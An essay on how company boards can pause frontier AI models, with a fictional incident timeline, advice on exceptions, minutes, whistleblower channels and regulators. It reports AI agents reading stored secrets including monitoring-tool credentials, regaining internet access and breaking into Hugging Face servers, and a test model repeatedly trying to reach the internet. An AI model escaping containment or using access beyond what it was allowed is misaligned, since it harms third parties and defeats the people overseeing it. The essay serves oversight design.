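Some pauses should be automatic. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's controls from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

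The stopping mechanism also has to be out of the agents' reach. In July, OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

### From an amber alert to a board decision

In this fictional case, a company is testing a new model's hacking abilities on a network that should have no route to the internet.

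| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | Monitors count 21 blocked attempts to reach the internet in a day. The alert level is 20, so the alert is amber and no new tests may start |
| 5 p.m. | The accountable executive and the safety officer hear about it |
| 6 p.m. | Nobody can explain the attempts, so the test pauses |
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | Logs show that another attempt succeeded and that the connection lasted six minutes. The limit is zero, so the alert turns red and all tests on that network pause |
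| 10:30 a.m. | The accountable executive and the safety officer hear about the connection |
| 1 p.m. | The committee's members get a phone call and a half-page notice |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | The accountable executive asks to restart that afternoon, because a launch is 12 days away. The safety officer objects in writing that nobody has retested the repair |
| 4 p.m. | The committee hears each of them alone. It refuses, but allows a small test for seven days on computers with no network connection |
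| The next Thursday, 4 p.m. | The exception ends. Outside testers have tried 40 times to get through the repaired network and failed each time. The committee approves a restart |

The full test has been paused for about nine days, and with five days left, the launch will probably slip. Forty failures are too few to rule out a true success rate as high as 7%, so the committee might ask for 300 more attempts over the next month.

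### Exceptions and minutes

An exception should expire automatically, so that the activity stops unless the board renews the exception. If directors renew the same exception twice, either the limit is wrong or the company isn't trying to meet it, and they should decide which.

Rewriting a limit can have the same effect as granting an exception with no end date. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for hacking. Revising rules after a failure makes sense, but the old limit should apply until directors approve the new one, as with a changed indicator.

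OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A board can ask for a short version of this documentation before any restart, which should explain what caused the problem, who retested the repair, and what would make the company stop again.

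The minutes of the meeting should record:

- when the alert went off, and when the directors heard about it;
- what they read, and whom they questioned without other managers present;
- the options they considered, including a full stop, and the best argument against the one they chose;
- the decision, the votes and the reasons; and
- when any exception ends, and who checks its conditions.

### Routes around management

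New York Stock Exchange rules require audit committees to meet separately with management, internal auditors and outside auditors. A safety committee can do the same at every regular meeting. It would first meet with the accountable executive, who might admit, with no other managers present, that a product launch had taken computing time from safety tests. It would then meet with the safety officer without the executive.

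Safety staff also need a standing right to write to the committee's chair or ask for a meeting without telling their managers. The company's confidentiality rules should state that doing so never counts as a leak. Directors may get complaints that have little to do with safety, so an assistant who works only for the committee can sort the messages, as long as the chair sees a list of every message.

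Such rights are worth little if people can lose their jobs for using them. Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, as Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was examining the incident from outside. He said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, said the reason given was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting and had failed to remove that access when she asked.

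OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. The three wrote that the firings had made current employees "afraid to speak."

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the committee should review the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who has recently investigated an incident or raised a safety concern. If the dismissal is justified, the review will also make that easier for the remaining staff to believe.

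California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes a concern to them has weaker legal protection.

### Whether a board can really stop a model

The directors' legal power depends on who can replace them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints a majority of the directors, and an ordinary shareholder vote can't remove them. Stokel-Walker notes that changing this structure would take substantial agreement among several parties. OpenAI's committee can halt a release on its own authority. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and could replace directors who stopped a model he wanted to release.

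Commercial pressure makes this power hard to use, though companies do sometimes stop models. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Seven weeks later, OpenAI published its safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra. Dropping one version costs much less than halting a whole line of models. No AI company's board is publicly known to have done either against its chief executive's wishes.

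Employees can also defeat a board by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. They have less reason to revolt when a board pauses one model for 30 days, under a limit the chief executive proposed, than when it fires the chief executive without explanation. Directors also need employees to shut down the computers, because they can't do it themselves. The ladder should name the engineers who would carry out a stop order, and drills should include an order from the committee.

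### Whether to leave this to regulators

One view is that boards are the wrong people to rely on, because they answer to owners who profit from a release and because a company that stops alone may lose customers to a competitor. Christiano thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require domestic and international coordination, although developers can do a lot by themselves, including slowing down.

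The opposite view is that only insiders can know enough in time to act. President Trump made part of this argument after the White House accord, when he said it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. The speed of events in July also supports this view. Agents regained internet access on July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's servers by July 11. Even under New York's coming 72-hour rule, a report could have arrived after the break-in had begun.

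But OpenAI's insiders had more than six weeks to act after the late May sightings, which was enough time. They had no clear duty to stop, and no one outside the company would penalize them for carrying on. Outsiders have since begun to apply that pressure. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and the company faces a class-action lawsuit over the break-in. Both came too late to help Hugging Face, but they give other boards a reason to prepare.

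Boards should therefore be responsible for stopping a model, and regulators for checking that boards can do so. A regulator could require every frontier developer to have a response ladder and test it with unannounced drills. Until a regulator has that power, the external auditors promised in the White House accord could run the drills and report the results directly to the board committees.
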